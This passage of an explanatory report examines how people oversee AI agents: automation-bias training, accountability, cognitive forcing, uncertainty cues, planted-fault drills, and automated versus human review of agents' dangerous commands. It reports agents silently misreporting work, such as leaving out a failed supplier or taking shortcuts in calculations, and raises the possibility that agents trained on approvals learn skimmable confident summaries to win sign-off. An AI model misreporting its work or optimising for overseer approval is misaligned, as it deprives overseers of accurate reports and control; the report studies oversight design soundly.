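In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the people who had only heard about failures, 80% missed it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced some. The groups were tiny, so these percentages are probably 8 out of 10 people and 2 out of 11. But the group with experience had also looked at more readings while nothing seemed wrong, about 19 a minute compared with 14, so the training increased both checking and the number of errors caught.

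The benefit didn't extend to checking the aid's diagnoses. When the aid named a fault, both groups opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify it. At the end of the test, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of participants accepted it, about equally in each group. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, the aid gave false diagnoses during training instead of missing faults. People then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely between alarms.

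A manager who has caught the agents misreading a price might therefore check prices more carefully but still not count the suppliers. Her training would have to include each kind of silent defect: a wrong currency, a missing row, a cost that leaves out freight. Someone could give her half an hour to check five old tables with known faults, then show her what she missed. Keeping the examples current is harder, because replacing a model may also change which faults occur.

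It is also unclear how long the effect of such training lasts, since participants were tested on the same day. When the aid failed to raise an alarm for the second time, the two groups did about equally well, with 22% and 18% missing the fault. The first group had apparently learned from one failure in the test what the second had learned during training. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey likewise found in *Misuse of automation* that failures influenced people more strongly than good performance did. But the faults in the simulated spacecraft eventually became obvious. The manager may never find out about supplier E, in which case her daily work won't reinforce the lesson.

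Explaining automation bias to users takes less effort than staging failures. In the flight experiment with 144 students, Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another that they must. A third group also learned about automation bias, the two kinds of error it leads to, and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong instructions, the groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59, respectively. Only the third group did reliably better than the others, making about a third fewer of these commission errors than the first group. Requiring students to check had no clear effect.

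None of the instructions reduced omission errors. Perhaps people can recall the warning when they are about to follow the system's instruction, but have nothing to remind them of it when an alarm is missing. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", because even the best-instructed students followed 43% of the system's wrong instructions.

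### Answering for the check

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to check the evidence first. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to account for their overall performance or their accuracy. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose decision aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

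By contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Imposing accountability may have made little difference because people who fly passengers for a living are already highly accountable.

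*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments on AI-generated office work, with 1,370 participants. In the first, people checked four social media posts for a clothing shop against a list of facts. Two posts were false, including one that listed the shop as open around the clock. Some participants were told to verify everything thoroughly, justify their decisions and submit the posts to a manager. Others were told that a basic check was enough and that no manager would look at the posts. Participants who felt less accountable rated themselves as more complacent, and those who rated themselves as more complacent accepted the false posts more often. The second experiment found the same pattern among 160 retail workers, regardless of how long they had worked in retail.

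These results are weaker evidence about errors than they first appear. Felt accountability had no significant direct effect on whether people accepted the false posts. The effect was entirely indirect, through self-rated complacency, and for one of the two posts the direct estimate had the opposite sign and was larger than the indirect one. The analyses also appear to use how accountable people felt rather than which instructions they were randomly assigned. If so, random assignment can't rule out the possibility that conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more.

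The later experiments suggest when accountability might matter most. In one, an AI-written refund report left out the customer's complaint about a missing charger. Participants who felt unaccountable tended to be more complacent, mainly when the refund procedure was complicated and they were told to imagine several other urgent tasks. In another, complacent participants were less willing to check an AI's appointment schedule, but only if they shared the work with a team. That fits the finding in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* that people stopped loafing when they expected feedback on their own performance.

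Le and Kunz also found that complacent participants were more inclined to accept an AI's mistake when their employer would judge them on following the procedure, but not when it would judge them on the result. Le and Kunz therefore recommend holding employees accountable for results.

That advice works badly for faults that don't show in the outcome. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed and then average those speeds across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group, and the answer happened to fall within the accepted range. A reviewer accountable only for the result would have had no reason to object. Similarly, nobody will blame the purchasing manager for losing a better offer from supplier E if nobody knows E's price.

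Holding users accountable for checking the work of a chain of agents would require some record of what they checked. A log of opened pages isn't enough, because about a fifth of the people who accepted the false diagnosis in Bahner and colleagues' study had opened every reading that disproved it. A coworker could instead occasionally pick one figure from the table and ask the manager to show where it came from. This takes both people's time, and it is fair only if the tool lets the manager find the source.

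### Thinking before accepting

Half of Skitka's 144 students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, but this made no difference to their errors. Notices in chat products to double-check important information work in much the same way, since a user can read them and continue without checking.

A cognitive forcing function goes further than a reminder by interrupting users so that they have to think before accepting the AI's answer. For example, the interface may ask for the user's own decision first or show the AI's suggestion only on request. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues compared such designs with ordinary explanations of an AI's recommendations. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations with the forcing designs, but they tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. Most of the benefit went to people with a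 high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing has made automation bias worse in some studies, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

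In 2025, Sander de Jong and colleagues proposed a milder form of forcing, in which the AI gives a partial explanation and the user has to complete the reasoning. According to *AI Watchdog*, partial solutions made people less likely to rely on wrong answers than no explanation did, but complete solutions worked better. This is some evidence against the theory that effort itself protects people. *AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Perhaps a complete solution helps because each step is easy to check. If so, the manager may gain more from a clipping she can read in two seconds than from a question that makes her stop and think.

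Users who work without seeing the AI's answer also lose the benefit of its correct answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. One form of help, called top-2 assistance, raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right but brought no significant gain on those it got wrong, which is a sign of overreliance. Other participants answered parts of each question without seeing the model's answers, and they showed no such sign. But on the questions the model got right, they scored 25.1 points lower than the top-2 group and about 8 points lower than people with no help.

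Forcing the manager to look up all five prices before she sees the table would waste most of the agents' work. The tool could instead ask her to read one randomly chosen price from a supplier's page and then reveal the agent's figure. If one of the four prices in the table is wrong, this check has a one-in-four chance of finding it. A better question might be "Which suppliers should appear, and what should cost include?" She can answer in seconds from what she already knows, and her answer would reveal the missing supplier and freight. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) similarly applies forcing to the AI's plan instead of its finished answer.

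Most of the evidence comes from single decisions, so it gives little indication of how carefully users check their hundredth table. A manager who is asked the same question every morning may soon type "all five, with freight" without looking at the rows.

### Marking the doubtful parts

An uncertainty cue is a phrase, such as "I'm not sure", that gives the user a reason to look more closely. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which such phrases made people less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording.

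In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) studied what people do after such a cue, using an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that cues motivate users to verify, and they found positive effects on user experience. People who checked by reading the agent's own explanation reported less trust and reliance than those who went to the sources, but found the process more seamless.

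Lower trust isn't necessarily an improvement, because the people who read the explanation became too suspicious if the answer was right. If it was wrong, the people who went to the sources trusted it too much. The reported results cover trust, reliance and experience, so we can't tell from them which method catches more errors. Reading an agent's own explanation isn't verification, though, which is a good reason to prefer the sources. Asisof and colleagues add that users need some expertise of their own to verify efficiently.

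Cues are easy to display, and they could show a busy user where to check. "Currency not confirmed" beside supplier C's price would probably have saved the manager from the euro error. But, like any warning, the cue would reach her only if each agent in the chain passed it on.

Cues that mark some figures as doubtful may also make the rest look as if someone had approved them. Suppose a report contains 40 figures, two of them wrong, and the agents mark eight as doubtful, including one of the wrong ones. A user who checks only those eight finds one error and misses the other. The error rate among the 32 unmarked figures is about 3%, not much lower than the 5% for the whole report. Cues also can't mark missing information, such as the price of a supplier left out of a table.

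### Planting faults on purpose

Airports use threat image projection to keep security screeners alert to weapons and bombs, which they almost never see. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, then displays a message saying it was a test. Screeners see more threats than they otherwise would, and their employer finds out how many they catch.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes something similar for people who work with AI. In a reliance drill, an investigator makes the AI give bad advice, typically by prompting it to make a mistake, and watches whether the user follows it. People who follow the advice when they would have done better alone may be relying on the AI too much. The paper describes how to identify these people, but a trial would be needed to find out whether drills improve their checking.

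Experiments with AI agents have so far used planted faults mainly to measure how well people check, as Anthropic did with its testers and Dissanayake and colleagues did with their programmers. The programmers improved after they saw which defects they had missed, which is the nearest thing to evidence that planted faults help people learn to check better.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call planted errors "canaries". They suggest that an employer could give someone who misses one a break, a different task or more training. They also suggest testing the agents with impossible tasks, such as summarising a deleted file. A developer could test the supplier tool by giving it a web address that never loads. If the finished table doesn't mention the failure, the user has direct evidence against the belief that every agent reports truthfully, which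 is one half of assumed alignment.

Planted faults are better for training than for grading individuals. Suppose the manager receives 100 tables a year and two contain a real fault. If her employer adds ten tables with planted faults, about 11% of her tables contain a fault instead of 2%, which should make her less used to finding nothing. But if she catches seven of the ten, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, which is too wide a range to grade her on. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without checking any better. The tool would have to withdraw each planted fault before anyone acted on it, and users might start to dismiss real faults as planted ones.

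### Fewer approvals in better places

Every other measure requires more attention from the user, but a developer can also stop asking users to approve trivial requests. In ten minutes a day, a user can review 100 requests for six seconds each, or four requests for two and a half minutes each.

Mitchell and colleagues describe several ways to make the change. A developer can define which actions an agent may take without asking, let it finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together, or require explicit verification before a step with serious consequences. Before such a step, the agent might offer alternatives instead of one recommendation to accept or reject.

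For the purchasing manager, this could mean two reviews. She would first approve the plan, including what "cost" covers, and then let the subagents open web pages without asking her. Before the order goes out, she would see the recommended supplier's price beside a clipping from its website. These two points also fit the simple rule for when to check. The second review has to include the source because the euro error arises between the two reviews.

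Some indirect evidence supports this arrangement. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But the testers approved most dangerous commands even early on, so sparing people the later prompts wouldn't be enough. A direct test would give half the users fewer prompts, plant the same dangerous action in both groups, and count how many people in each group stop it.

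Steps that people no longer see have to be monitored some other way. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, far more than people did. People caught only six that the check had let through, which would raise the total blocked to 89.6%. For commands like these, adding routine human approval to the automated check therefore makes almost no difference. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

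### Should users carry the burden?

Users can't arrange most of these measures alone. The manager can't add clippings to the interface, plant faults in her own tables or give herself more time. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies and policymakers keep telling users to audit, review and double-check, even though the mechanisms for doing so are "virtually absent". They argue that developers and deployers (the organisations that put agents to work) have to make oversight possible.

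Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who works with an agent is trying to get a task done and is also supposed to supervise the agent, which works at a speed and volume that few people can follow. Over time, the supervisor loses skill, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, and approves more quickly. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of good work and train on them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would win approval even faster.

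They want developers to slow users down at important moments and to test whether users are still paying attention. Employers should provide training, breaks and rotation, have people regularly do the task without AI, and stop rewarding sheer output. The person who approves an agent's work should not profit from its approval.

Decades of human factors research support the first part of this argument. The claim that supervising agents erodes skill rests more on self-reports and on studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop through training as a possibility but don't measure it. Some of the remedies they list have a poor or mixed record, such as asking for the user's decision first. They don't expect any single remedy to be enough, but it isn't clear that combining several weak ones would be enough either.

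Passi and Singh reach a similar conclusion from their fieldwork. A user can intervene usefully only if she knows enough about the agent, can observe its work and has some control over it. They say developers tend to focus on intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. They describe a system whose five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

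They propose that developers let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, explain how each control affects the agent's work, and show information that matters for the particular task and user. A researcher in the biology laboratory got this kind of information by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines didn't, he knew at a glance that something had gone wrong earlier. The equivalent for the manager might be a line reading "5 suppliers requested, 4 found".

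They propose that organisations deploying a system first secure access to incident records and the right to an independent review. Organisations should give oversight only to people with the time, training and power to halt the work, and should add reviews by teams and by the organisation as a whole. Otherwise users become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little chance to prevent. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) says of automated decisions in general that adding a human doesn't in itself ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

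The European Union's AI Act also divides this responsibility between providers and deployers, a split that Laux and Ruschemeier describe as asymmetric in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They explain that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of automation bias. Skitka's experiment suggests that awareness alone would reduce only one of the two kinds of error.

The opposing view is that people are the wrong choice for routine review, however well supported, because, unlike automated checks, they can tire after fifty prompts. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 2.4% involved serious unrequested harm under automated review, compared with 6.3% under manual approval. Users choose their own mode, however, so the review method may not explain the whole difference. Paul McDonagh-Smith of MIT Sloan, quoted in Reworked, describes a division of labour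 in which people define intent, context and accountability while machines handle scale and speed.

Some who hold this view add that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, or that better alignment will make close supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts and asks for permission, often in the middle of a long plan. They also think agents are changing faster than people can adapt. They say the necessary progress in alignment has not been demonstrated, and they point out that training on users' preferences may reward the fluent, agreeable answers that discourage checking. Passi and Singh expect that better agents will still fail, though less often, and that the rarer failures will be harder to notice.

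Defenders of automated review can answer that the realistic alternative is review by a tired person, and that making review more work may lead people to avoid it altogether. Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto adopted automated review because constant permission requests were leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. A developer who adds thoughtful questions to every step could lead users to do the same.

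The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Mitchell and colleagues want machines to verify properties that need no judgement, and Anthropic wants people to review the most consequential changes. The evidence favours machine checks for dangerous commands, but it doesn't cover questions such as whether "cost" includes freight, which only the manager can settle.

Automation also leaves open who is responsible for what the check misses, which in Anthropic's test was 11% of the dangerous commands. Where people still review the work, someone has to pay for their time. If a manager receives twenty tables a week and takes five minutes to check each against its sources, she needs an hour and forty minutes a week. If her employer tells her to verify everything but doesn't give her that time, the instruction mainly determines who gets blamed for errors.
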